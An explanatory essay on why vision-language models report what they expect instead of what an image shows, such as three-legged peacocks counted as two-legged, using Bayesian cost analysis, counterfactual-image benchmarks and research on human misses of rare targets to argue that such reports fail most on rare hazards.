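# Why perception reports shaped by learned expectations fail on rare and hazardous situations

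## How a model turns an image into a report, and the argument about rare cases

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, answer questions about medical scans and, increasingly, describe the road ahead of a self-driving car. A VLM's answer depends partly on the picture and partly on what pictures of that kind usually contain. The two agree most of the time, but when they conflict, the model can report what is usual instead of what is in the picture. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models shown a clear image of a three-legged peacock often answer two when asked how many legs are visible.

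The model's answer of two is correct for peacocks in general but wrong for this one. The answer is a *perception report*, a model's statement in words of what is present or happening in its visual input. Perception reports range from a single number to a running commentary on a drive. Errors like the peacock one matter because unusual scenes include many of the dangerous ones, and because a person who supervises an AI system may know the scene only through the model's words.

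### From image to words

Most VLMs have three main parts. An *image encoder* divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers summarising its appearance. A *projector*, usually a small neural network, converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The *language model* then reads the converted patches and the user's question as one sequence and writes the answer. The survey *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents this as the standard design, in which the encoder holds only a minor share of the model's parameters, the numbers set by training.

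Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the whole arrangement in one line, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

p(a | x, q) = f( a | [P(E(x)) ; emb(q)] )

Here x is the image, q the question and a the answer. E is the encoder, P the projector, and emb(q) the question in the language model's numerical form. The square brackets join the image patches and the question into one sequence, and the language model f gives each possible answer a probability given that sequence. The formula has no separate channel for vision. The language model receives the patches that show a peacock in the same form as the word "peacock" and processes both with the same machinery.

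The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes probabilities for the next token, picks one and adds it to the sequence. Each word therefore depends on the image, the question and the words already written. For example, once the model has written "a peacock", those words become part of the input for anything it goes on to write about legs.

The parts can differ greatly in size. Lee and colleagues used a projector of about 50 million parameters to connect an encoder of about 400 million to GLM-5.2, a language model of 743 billion. They trained only the projector, so the language model's parameters still reflected training on text alone. Most developers now train the parts together at some stage. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes this approach for a widely used family of open models. The team first trained the projector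 alone on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images and similar material, then trained all three parts together on about a trillion tokens. They then lengthened the inputs that the model could handle, and finished with worked examples of reasoning, imitation of stronger models and reinforcement learning. The same model takes in video as groups of frames, each preceded by a written timestamp.

### Where expectation enters

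A *learned prior* is the model's expectation of what a scene contains before it takes the image into account. The model acquires this expectation in training, and each stage of training can contribute to it.

Models usually learn from text before they learn from images, and text alone teaches them a good deal about how the world looks. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models can write code that draws whole scenes. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of facts they learn from text: the US flag has 50 stars, and chickens have two legs. Lee and colleagues tested how far such knowledge reaches by removing the images from MMMU, a benchmark of expert-level questions about images. GLM-5.2 answered 63.6% of the questions correctly without the images and 71.4% with them, while random guessing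 would score 26.4%. Lee and colleagues call the language model that answers without the image "the prior".

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, put a number on the pull of the text in a single case. Their models fill in a blank in a caption such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach." A VLM may supply *volleyball*, although in the photograph the women are playing soccer and it is the men who are playing volleyball. The score compares the probabilities that the model gives the two words when it has only the caption:

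prior score = P(volleyball | text) / [ P(volleyball | text) + P(soccer | text) ]

A value near 1 means the wording alone strongly favours volleyball, while a value near one half means it barely favours either answer. In the second case, the image should more easily determine the answer.

Captions introduce a different bias, because people who describe pictures leave out what seems too obvious to mention. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) observe that someone posting a photograph would sooner write "at the game today!" than report that 37 people are in it and that they are behind a field. People also rarely mention what is absent from a picture. The researchers searched LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion images with text from the web, for several kinds of wording and checked samples by hand. They estimated that about 1.7% of the captions actually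 count something in the image and only about 0.1% contain a real negation. Training sets with captions that language models had helped to write showed the same gaps, though less severely. A model trained on captions therefore learns what people chose to mention, which poorly reflects what the pictures contain.

The last entry point for learned expectations is *instruction tuning*, in which a model practises on example questions and answers. Han and colleagues added a preliminary round that used questions about images but withheld the images. The average score over 16 visual benchmarks still rose, from 38.6% to 39.6% in one model and from 37.3% to 38.2% in another. Scores improved most on questions that call for knowledge, and fell on reading text and charts. Part of the gain came from practice with the format, but Han and colleagues also attribute it to models making better use of what they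 already knew to answer without relying on the image. They advise against making the extra round standard practice. Their experiments used language models to which vision was added later. Models that learn from text and images together from the start may form their priors differently.

A learned prior can differ from the *base rate*, which is how often something occurs in the setting where people use the model. Kamath and colleagues note that "green banana" is a more common phrase than "yellow banana", because writers mention the colour mainly when it is unexpected. A model that relied on phrase counts alone would expect most bananas to be green. (In practice VLMs cope well with colours, which they can learn from other objects.) Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, including chest X-rays and photographs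 of skin, without attaching any image. They repeated each request 200 times. "Normal" was among the most common single answers, but diagnoses of disease, including heart attacks and melanoma, clearly outnumbered it in total. So a learned prior can favour disease even in a clinic where most images are normal.

### Why recalling and looking give the same answer

Wang and colleagues distinguish the *prior answer*, which the learned prior favours, from the *grounded answer*, which the image supports. When a model is asked how many legs an ordinary peacock has, both answers are "two". For a three-legged peacock, the prior answer is still "two" but the grounded answer is "three". An input for which the two answers differ is a *prior-conflicting case*.

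A model can work out how many legs an animal has by counting them in the image, or by recognising the animal and recalling how many legs such animals have. Vo and colleagues describe the second method, a shortcut, with the line "I am seeing a chicken, so there must be two legs". The shortcut gives the right answer for an ordinary chicken. When Vo and colleagues asked five leading models of early 2025 to identify and count things in unaltered images of animals, logos, flags and board games, every model answered every question correctly, which either method could explain. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses humped camels and orange basketballs to make the general point that, as long as expectation and image agree, high accuracy may look exactly like real attention to the image.

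Suppose a model reports what is in the image with probability w and what it has learned to expect with probability 1 − w, and does both without error. It is always right on typical scenes, for any w, but on prior-conflicting cases it is right only with probability w. Models with w = 0.9 and w = 0.1 would therefore both get a perfect score on a test made of typical scenes. Real models combine the two sources in more complicated ways and also miscount, but such a test still makes it hard to tell how much they rely on the image.

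At least one strong recent VLM does use images when the text gives few clues to the answer. On *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of 522 visual tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them. It remains an open question what the model reports when the text or the type of scene suggests one answer and the image shows another.

### The argument

From these pieces one can build an argument about rare cases, with five premises.

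1. Perception reports mix visual evidence with learned priors, and where the two conflict the prior often wins.
2. Rare situations are where the learned prior is most often wrong.
3. Many hazards are rare or atypical.
4. Ordinary training and average scores do not correct this.
5. The people who oversee an AI system often see only its report.

The conclusion is that perception reports mislead most where they matter most.

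Expectations learned from ordinary scenes tend to fit rare ones less well, but this is not a truism, because learned priors don't simply copy base rates. A prior can be wrong about something common, as with the banana, or happen to be right about something rare. The strength of the tendency will vary with the subject and the training data.

Road traffic is the usual example of the link between rarity and danger. Engineers speak of *corner cases*, which Manalu, Hoang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* as rare, safety-critical events far outside routine traffic. The premise is only that many hazards are unusual. Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues (2026) insist in *Hazard or Anomaly?* that a hazard and an anomaly are different things, and the argument does not apply to a danger that looks exactly as the model expects.

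The usual training objective rewards a model for giving high probability to the reference answer, averaged over all the examples. It rewards a correct "two" equally whether the model recalled the number or counted the objects. Rare examples also contribute few terms to the average. Developers sometimes add to this emphasis on the familiar. For the part of Qwen3-VL's training data that teaches knowledge of particular things, the Qwen Team sampled prominent ones more heavily and rare ones in smaller proportions, so that the model would get a sufficient signal about the prominent ones. They also searched their caption data for thinly covered regions and added examples there. Developers can therefore counter the emphasis on the familiar, but the argument's premise is about what happens by default.

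Many benchmark questions can be answered without looking at the image, so a high average score is weak evidence that a model would notice an unusual detail such as a third leg. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five models the text of 23,250 questions from 18 widely used benchmarks, without the images, and sampled eight answers per question from each model. They discarded a question if the models' average accuracy passed 50%, or 80% for yes/no questions, which removed 9,465 questions (40.7% of the total). Asadi and colleagues tested four leading 2025 systems on six benchmarks without images and found that they kept, on average, 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images.

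The final premise is that people who rely on a model's report may be unable to tell from its wording that it is wrong. Learned driving systems don't explain their reasoning as they drive, and Manalu and colleagues present plain-language explanations as a way for operators to oversee them. Leading commercial driving systems have begun to use VLMs for live narration. Someone who can see the road can check the narration against it, but someone who has only the narration must judge it by its wording. One failure that Manalu and colleagues name is a fluent, confident description that omits the hazard. When Asadi and colleagues tested models without images, the models also described nonexistent pictures with no sign of doubt, in prose that read like a description of a real one.

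The word "most" in the conclusion refers to rates. If the argument is right, a larger share of reports will be wrong when something unusual happens, and these errors will do more harm. Ordinary scenes may still produce more wrong reports in total because they are so much more common. The direction of the error depends on the prior. A prior that favours an empty road leads to missed hazards, while one that favours disease, like Gemini 3 Pro's, leads to false alarms.

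## Why errors gather on rare cases even when average accuracy is high

It can be reasonable to rely on expectations. If dark patches on a road are nearly always shadows, an observer should want more evidence before reporting a hole than before reporting a shadow. How much more depends on how rare holes are and how much harm a missed one would do. *Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this precise. It also distinguishes the misses that even a perfect reasoner would make from those caused by giving a learned prior too much weight.

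### A hazard at odds of 1 to 1,000

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a hazard are the probability that the scene contains one divided by the probability that it does not. For a scene with image x:

odds(hazard | x) = odds(hazard) × P(x | hazard) / P(x | clear)

The term odds(hazard) is the *prior odds*, the odds of a hazard before anyone looks at the image. The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of such an image when a hazard is present divided by its probability when the road is clear. Multiplying the two gives the *posterior odds*.

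Suppose the prior odds of a hazard are 1 to 1,000, and a blurry image is 200 times as likely if there is a hazard as if the road is clear. The posterior odds are then 0.001 × 200 = 0.2, a probability of about 17%. The image makes a hazard far more likely than before, but a clear road is still five times as likely as a hazard. A system that reports the most likely state will therefore report "clear", and in scenes like this one it will be right five times out of six.

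The likeliest state is not always the best one to report, because a missed hazard can cost far more than a false alarm. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the general rule: choose the option with the lowest expected cost, even if that means acting on the less probable possibility. A bank, for example, can reasonably refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. If correct reports cost nothing and p is the probability of a hazard, saying "clear" costs p × (cost of a miss) on average, and reporting a hazard costs (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). Reporting the hazard is cheaper when

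p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for reporting a hazard is a probability of 1/101, or about 1%. The hazard in the example is well above that threshold at 17%, so the report should mention it.

Now suppose that the reporter gives its expectations too much weight. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, and a weight k on the prior can then represent the bias:

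log odds(hazard | x) = k × log odds(hazard) + log likelihood ratio

With k = 1, this is Bayes' rule. With k = 1.5, prior odds of 1 to 1,000 act like odds of 1 to about 31,600, and the posterior odds fall from 0.2 to about 0.006. That is below the 1% threshold, so the reporter leaves the hazard out even though it fully accounts for the consequences of errors.

The table gives the likelihood ratio that an image must reach before each kind of reporter mentions the hazard.

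| Weight on the prior | Reporter that names the likeliest state | Reporter with a threshold of about 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (k = 1) | 1,000 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Too heavy (k = 1.5) | about 31,600 to 1 | about 316 to 1 |

Only the reporter with both the correct weight and the 1% threshold reports the hazard when the image favours it 200 to 1.

### Three causes of a miss

Sometimes the evidence is ambiguous. If the image had favoured the hazard only 5 to 1, the posterior odds would have been 0.005, and a reporter with the right prior and threshold would still have said "clear". It would occasionally be wrong, and only better evidence, such as from a sharper camera or a second look, would help.

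A miss can also come from a threshold that ignores how much harm each kind of error does. Here the reporter has the right probability of a hazard, 17%, but says "clear" because a clear road is more likely. Elkan notes that standard learning methods aim for accuracy, which implicitly sets the threshold at 50%. If a system outputs its probabilities, its users can easily apply a lower threshold. They can also correct for a new base rate by multiplying the odds by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old ones, as long as hazards and clear scenes each look the same in both settings. Both corrections require the probability, which a perception report usually leaves out. Someone who reads "the road is clear" cannot tell whether the model gave a hazard a probability of 17% or one in a million.

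Developers could instead change the proportions of ordinary and hazardous examples in the training data. Elkan derives the proportions needed. If missing a hazard is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and the learner reports a hazard when its estimated probability is above 50%, the developer would keep only one in every hundred ordinary examples. But Elkan also argues that rebalancing has little effect on the decision trees and simple Bayesian classifiers then in common use, and recommends computing decisions from the estimated probabilities instead.

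The remaining cause is an *overweighted prior*. The model may give its expectation too much weight, or the expectation may be more extreme than the base rate. The two are equivalent in this example, because a model with an expected hazard rate of one scene in 31,600 makes the same reports as one that uses the true rate with a weight of 1.5. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out that the best decision rule depends only on the product of prior and cost. Overweighting the prior by 1.5 therefore has the same effect here as cutting the cost of a miss from 100 to about 3. An observer who sees only the reports on blurry images could not tell an overweighted prior from a disregard for costs.

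Clear images can help show whether a model gives its prior too much weight. Suppose that one peacock in a million has three legs, and that a sharp photograph favours three legs over two by 10 million to 1. With the correct weight on the prior, the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of three, so even a reporter that ignores how harmful each error would be would say "three". With a weight of 1.5, the odds become 100 to 1 in favour of two. If a model gives the usual answer about an image that anyone could read correctly, it is therefore probably overweighting its prior. This makes experiments with counterfactual images, which are edited to show something untypical, very informative. However, the likelihood ratio depends on what the model extracts from the image, and the model's encoding may barely register a leg that is obvious to a person.

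### Whether real models combine evidence this way

In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) tested the additive formula on four small open models. They used 2,765 questions for which an image and a short passage supported different answers, such as a photograph of a blue sky with a passage about a grey one. For each question, they measured in log odds how strongly the model preferred one answer to the other when given the question alone, with the passage, with the image, and with both. They also blurred the images and replaced words in the passages to make each source less reliable.

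They then tried to predict the models' preferences when both sources were present by adding the prior to a weighted sum of the evidence from each source. They fitted the weights on cases where at most one source was degraded and tested them on cases where both were. The formula accounted for 80–86% of the variation in three models' preferences and 69% in the fourth's. A rule in which the model follows whichever source makes it more confident did much worse. So these models seem to blend their sources roughly as a Bayesian reasoner would.

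The fitted weights give less support to the idea that models overweight their priors. When Barua and colleagues let the weight on the prior vary, it was between 1.01 and 1.19 in three of the models. In Qwen3.5 it was only 0.53–0.66, below the weight of 1 that Bayes' rule requires. But the experiment could not detect every kind of overweighting. Barua and colleagues defined visual evidence as the change that an image makes to the model's preference. If a model already relies too much on its prior when given only an image, this definition counts the excess as part of the visual evidence. They also did not vary the priors separately from the evidence, which they suggest doing with counterfactual images.

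### What average accuracy hides

Suppose that hazards appear in 0.1% of scenes, and that a model reads the other 99.9% with 99.5% accuracy. If it reports only 20% of the hazards, its overall accuracy is

0.999 × 99.5% + 0.001 × 20% = 99.42%

If it reports 90% of them, its overall accuracy is 99.49%. This very large improvement in safety raises the score by only 0.07 percentage points, less than if accuracy on ordinary scenes rose from 99.5% to 99.6%. In a test of 10,000 scenes, the better model would get just seven more answers right, about as much as the score would vary by chance between such tests.

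Over a million scenes, the improvement cuts missed hazards from 800 to 100, while the model still makes about 5,000 errors on ordinary scenes. If a missed hazard does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the total harm falls by more than four fifths.

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) report this kind of imbalance in DriveLM-nuScenes, an influential set of questions and answers about driving scenes. In its multiple-choice questions about what the car carrying the camera would do next, about 78.6% of the correct answers were "going straight". A model that always gave this answer would score over 70% but get every turn wrong. Xie and colleagues add that fine-tuning on such data encourages a model to memorise the majority answer. Turning is not a hazard, so the finding concerns only rarity, but a high average could hide errors on rare hazards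 in the same way.

For their own benchmark, DriveBench, Xie and colleagues resampled the questions to balance the answers. They also removed questions that could not be answered from a single frame, favouring those that OpenAI's GPT-4o could answer. They tested 12 VLMs with clean images, with 15 kinds of degraded image and with no image. The models often scored about as well without images as with them. Xie and colleagues attribute this largely to unbalanced data and to scoring methods that reward plausible text. The models could recognise that an image was degraded, but mentioned it only when asked directly.

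The problem is older than VLMs. Elkan describes how C4.5, a well-known program for learning decision trees, often reduced a tree to a single node when all classes but one were rare. The resulting classifier put every example in the common class, which made it useless wherever missing a rare case had serious consequences.

Evaluators can avoid the problem by reporting a separate *miss rate*, the share of real hazards missing from the reports. In the example above, the miss rate falls from 80% to 10%. But a random sample of 10,000 scenes would contain only about ten hazards, too few to measure the rate well. Evaluators therefore have to collect hazardous scenes deliberately, and the result depends on which hazards they choose.

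### People write about the unusual

The calculations so far assume that a model gives rare things a low probability. But models learn many of their expectations from text, and people write about what is unusual. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, call the gap between how often things happen and how often people mention them *reporting bias*. In about a trillion words of web text, they found "murdered" almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" about 15 times as often as "was on time". In the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed about once every 122,000 miles and aeroplanes about once every 80 million miles. Yet plane crashes appeared in the text more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

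A model whose prior came directly from such counts would overestimate how often planes crash. For dramatic events, the learned prior may therefore be too high, and the typical error would be a false alarm. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) describes a related effect, in which language models have more trouble separating likely events from unlikely ones because people discuss unusual events so extensively. Impossible events hardly appear in text, and the models correctly give them low probabilities.

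Not everything rare gets this extra attention. Gordon and Van Durme suggest that people leave out even unusual facts if they are trivial, such as a scratch on someone's left arm. A cable lying across a path may also go unmentioned until somebody trips over it. A model can still learn what is normal from text that seldom states it, if it picks up what sentences about exceptions imply. "The tree had no branches" implies that trees usually have them, and "Both my legs hurt" implies that people usually have two.

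Larger models seem to learn more than raw counts. Earlier studies had repeatedly found that smaller models exaggerate reporting bias. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked language models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, for the typical colours of objects, and concluded that very large models can overcome some forms of this bias, namely those that come from words often appearing close together.

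Image captions have a different gap, which matters more for hazards. They rarely describe what could happen next, which is what makes a situation hazardous. Kamath and colleagues estimate that only about 0.2% of the captions in LAION-2B, the web collection they searched, describe what comes before or after the moment in the picture. Annotators for COCO, a widely used set of captioned photographs, were instructed not to describe what might have happened in the past or future.

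Kamath and colleagues tested whether people could supply this information if asked, by paying them to caption 100 COCO photographs under different instructions. With the original COCO instructions, two of the 100 captions described something before or after the pictured moment, and two mentioned something absent. When the researchers asked for both, the numbers rose to 44 and 52. Asking for longer captions did not have the same effect, because people mostly added more of what they already tended to mention.

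More data of the same kind may not close the gap. Kamath and colleagues tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and found that neither larger models nor more training data improved performance on before-and-after questions. But OpenCLIP is much simpler than current VLMs. OpenAI's o1 scored 97% on the same questions, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI has not published o1's training data, so the source of its advantage is unknown.

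Reporting bias therefore weakens the premise that learned priors fail on rare cases. The effect is strongest for notorious dangers, which people write about constantly, and weaker for small departures from the ordinary that nobody thinks worth recording.

### People also miss what is rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this *low-prevalence effect* in 2005. As *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) recounts, people who searched images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers have since found the effect in searches of various images, including baggage scans, mammograms and images of skin lesions.

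For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's 14 breast radiologists over nine months. Only about 1% of all cases had cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six in the later session. The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists knew the later session was an experiment, though Evans and colleagues argue that this should, if anything, have made them less careful.

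Drivers miss even highly dangerous hazards more often when hazards are rare. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, analysed experiments in which drivers watched dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second and said whether each contained a hazard. Other drivers had rated how dangerous each clip looked. When participants were told after each clip whether they were right, they missed hazards in the most dangerous quarter of clips at least twice as often when 4% of clips contained a hazard as when 50% did.

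People may miss even more items when those items are extremely rare. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied millions of searches in a game where players looked for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%.

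People seem to miss rare targets largely because they need stronger evidence before reporting one. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that when targets are rare, people usually find a smaller share of them but also raise fewer false alarms. In Song and Wolfe's analysis, a clip had to look more dangerous before people would call it a hazard when hazards were rare. The required level rose by 0.30 on a danger scale from 0 to 1 when people received feedback, and by 0.13 when they did not. Evans and colleagues think such caution is normally sensible, since someone who seems to see a flying saucer is probably mistaken. It becomes a problem in tasks like cancer screening, where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

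Other explanations have less to do with judgement. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses were hasty responses that people corrected when they could. Similarly, Song and Wolfe found that for the most dangerous clips, the effect of rarity was no longer statistically reliable when people could correct their answers. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked them whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity.

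These explanations make the human effect a poor guide to why VLMs miss things. A VLM does not get bored or press the wrong key. People also adjust to how often targets have appeared recently, but a VLM that handles each image in a new conversation has no recent images to adjust to, so its prior stays as it was after training. The human results still matter for choosing safeguards, because a person who checks the reports of a mostly accurate model is also searching for something rare and is likely to miss some of the errors. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes the effect as hard to reduce.

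## What models report when an image contradicts expectation

The argument's first premise is that when an image conflicts with a model's learned expectations, the model often reports what it expects instead of what the image shows. Researchers test this mostly with counterfactual images. Their results support the premise, but how often this happens depends heavily on the model and on what it has to report.

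### Extra legs and missing stars

In a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Vo and colleagues tested five models on subjects the models knew well. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five scored 100% on the unaltered subjects. The researchers then changed one feature of each subject and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Ignorance of the subjects therefore cannot explain the models' errors on the altered versions.

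The VLMBias collection holds 1,392 images in seven domains. Birds have three legs and mammals have five. Car and shoe logos have the wrong number of rings, stripes or curves, and flags have one star or stripe too many or too few. Chessboards have a piece missing or replaced, and game boards have an extra or missing row or column. In the grids, the number of dots or strokes per cell follows a simple pattern except in one cell. The seventh domain consists of optical illusions.

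The table gives the five models' average results in the six counting domains. The last column shows how often they gave the usual number for the subject or, in the grids, the number that fits the pattern.

| Domain | Correct | Usual number |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2% | 94% |
| Logos | 6% | 93% |
| Flags | 9% | 89% |
| Chess pieces | 26% | 68% |
| Game boards | 2% | 93% |
| Patterned grids | 22% | 43% |

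For the illusions, the models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether two circles are the same size. They answered 78% of the classic versions correctly, in which the circles are equal but look unequal. In other versions the circles differed in size, and accuracy fell to 24% because the models mostly still gave the textbook answer that they were equal.

Average accuracy across the seven domains was 17.05%, and 75.7% of answers matched the wrong answer the researchers had predicted. The illusions domain raises the average because it includes the classic versions and random guessing would score 50%. The other six domains average about 11%.

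Unlike the rest, the grids used patterns that the researchers had invented, so the models could not have memorised them. The models still often gave the number that the neighbouring cells implied. An expectation can therefore also come from elsewhere in the picture, which matters for any scene where one detail breaks a regular pattern.

Some of the questions are hard for other reasons. A car's emblem fills little of the picture, and the models scored 0.4% on car logos, compared with 17.6% on shoe logos. A Go board has 19 lines in each direction, which are tedious to count. But difficulty seeing detail is not the main problem, because tripling the images' width and height raised average accuracy only from 15% to 18%. The models also did poorly on questions that did not ask for a number. When Vo and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", the models were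 right 25% of the time for altered subjects and 100% of the time for unaltered ones.

Repeating the questions would rarely have exposed the errors. The researchers asked o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 every question five times, and on average each model gave its most common answer 93% of the time. At least one of the five answers was correct for only 27% of the questions. The two models' stated confidence averaged 91%.

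People also sometimes give the usual answer when they only glimpse an image. Vo and colleagues showed 78 volunteers the animal images for 0.2 to 2 seconds. After 0.2 seconds, the volunteers counted the legs of altered animals correctly 50% of the time and gave the usual number 34% of the time. After 2 seconds, these figures were 94% and 5%, which suggests the extra legs are easy to see with enough time.

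Newer models have improved unevenly. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 30.7% on VLMBias and xAI's Grok 4 scored 17.7%. Much of GPT-5's gain came from the chess pieces, where it scored 85%, but it counted animal legs correctly only 5% of the time. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports that two small open versions of Qwen2.5-VL were almost always right about unaltered animals and never right about altered ones.

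Image generators have a similar weakness, which made the test harder to build. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to draw an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four.

### Errors that land on the usual number

A wrong count can come from a learned prior or from an inability to count. VLMBias does not fully separate the two, because some of its questions involve large numbers, which VLMs count less accurately. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) separates them better, using 554 matched pairs of images that cover 379 subjects, from animals and vehicles to food and currency symbols. One image in each pair shows a familiar subject, and the other is a copy with a different number of one part, such as a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. The viewpoint, lighting and background stay the same. Most of the numbers are small, and the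 researchers checked by hand that every altered part was clearly visible.

The 16 models tested were 14 open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Each question offered four numbers: the true one, the usual one and two others. The models had to answer without reasoning first.

Models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the typical images and 49.5% on the altered ones, and every model did worse on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on typical images, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on altered ones. The open models Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B scored 64.6% and 62.1% on the altered images. Someone who chose the model with the highest accuracy on typical images would therefore have chosen one that was wrong about more than half of the altered ones.

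People scored 98.9% on the typical images and 97.5% on the altered ones. These scores are probably slightly higher than one person working alone would get, because each answer was the majority vote of 25 people who had passed a short screening test. But people's accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, compared with 42 for the models, so the alterations made the images hardly any harder for people to read.

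On the altered images, the models gave the true number 49.5% of the time, the usual number 39.1% of the time and one of the other two numbers 11.4% of the time, so the usual number made up 77% of the errors. If the models had failed to count and picked one of the three wrong options at random, it would have made up about a third.

Someone who miscounts three legs is more likely to say two or four than nine. The usual number is often close to the true one, so ordinary miscounting would produce it fairly often. Two further results make miscounting an unlikely explanation for most of the errors. When Alzahrani and colleagues removed the options and let the models give any number, the usual number still made up about 74% of the errors. The models also tended to report too few parts when the researchers had added some, and too many when the researchers had removed some. A model that only overlooked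 parts would report too few in both cases.

Difficulty with counting still plays some part. On altered images, accuracy fell from 69% when the true number was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Accuracy on typical images showed no such decline, probably because the models did not need to count the legs of an ordinary spider to answer eight.

Models also made more errors when the usual number rarely varies. They gave the usual number for 73% of altered insects and other crawling creatures, but for only 9% of altered houses and other buildings. Ants all have the same number of legs, while cottages differ in how many chimneys they have. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if strong priors cause the errors, but insect legs are also thin and numerous, which may account for some of the difference.

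The expectation seems to come more from recognising the subject in the picture than from reading its name in the question. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names with general terms, such as "this animal" for "this parrot", the results barely changed.

In CounterCount, about 56% of the answers that matched either the image or the prior matched the image. This supports the premise that models often follow the prior, but not that they usually do. In VLMBias, the 2025 models followed the prior so consistently when counting animal legs that "usually" would understate it.

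### Why missing parts are harder to report

The models made far more prior-driven errors when something was missing. In CounterCount, they gave the usual number for 64–67% of images with parts removed, such as a cat with three legs, and for 22–36% of images with parts added, such as a cat with three tails. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that missing parts are easier to overlook and that models fill the gap with what they know.

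A missing body part should be harder to detect than an extra one. An extra tail is an object in the picture, with its own patches for the encoder to represent. A missing leg leaves only ordinary grass or floor where the leg would have been, so a model has to compare the picture with what a complete cat looks like to detect the gap.

Ordinary photographs also give models a reason to disregard such gaps. A dog photographed from the side often has one leg hidden behind another, but the correct leg count is still four. In Bayesian terms, three visible legs are only weak evidence against a dog having four, because photographs of four-legged dogs often show three. Five visible legs are much stronger evidence, since no camera angle can add a leg. Training captions do little to correct this, because people seldom write about what is absent.

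Additions can also be hard to notice. Every altered animal in VLMBias had an extra leg, and the models nearly always missed it. A fifth leg among four similar ones is much harder to spot than the five heads on one CounterCount giraffe. Still, the difference is a bad sign for hazards that consist of something missing, such as a manhole without its cover or a gap in a guard rail.

### Beyond counting

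Counting is convenient for researchers because the answers are exact, but most perception reports are about other things. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 in five domains, showing them the original and altered images together under neutral labels. The table gives the share of correct answers and, in brackets, the share that followed the prior.

| Domain | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
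|---|---|---|
| Industry | 86% (13%) | 76% (24%) |
| Existence | 65% (26%) | 54% (35%) |
| Fashion | 55% (45%) | 42% (58%) |
| Medical | 40% (59%) | 36% (62%) |
| Counting | 27% (73%) | 29% (68%) |

Counting was the hardest domain for both models, so results from counting alone would exaggerate the problem. But the medical images were not much easier, and in every domain except existence almost all of the errors followed the prior. The models had an advantage in this version of the test because they could compare each altered image with the original. GPT-5 scored about 8 points lower on average when it saw only the altered image, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored about the same either way.

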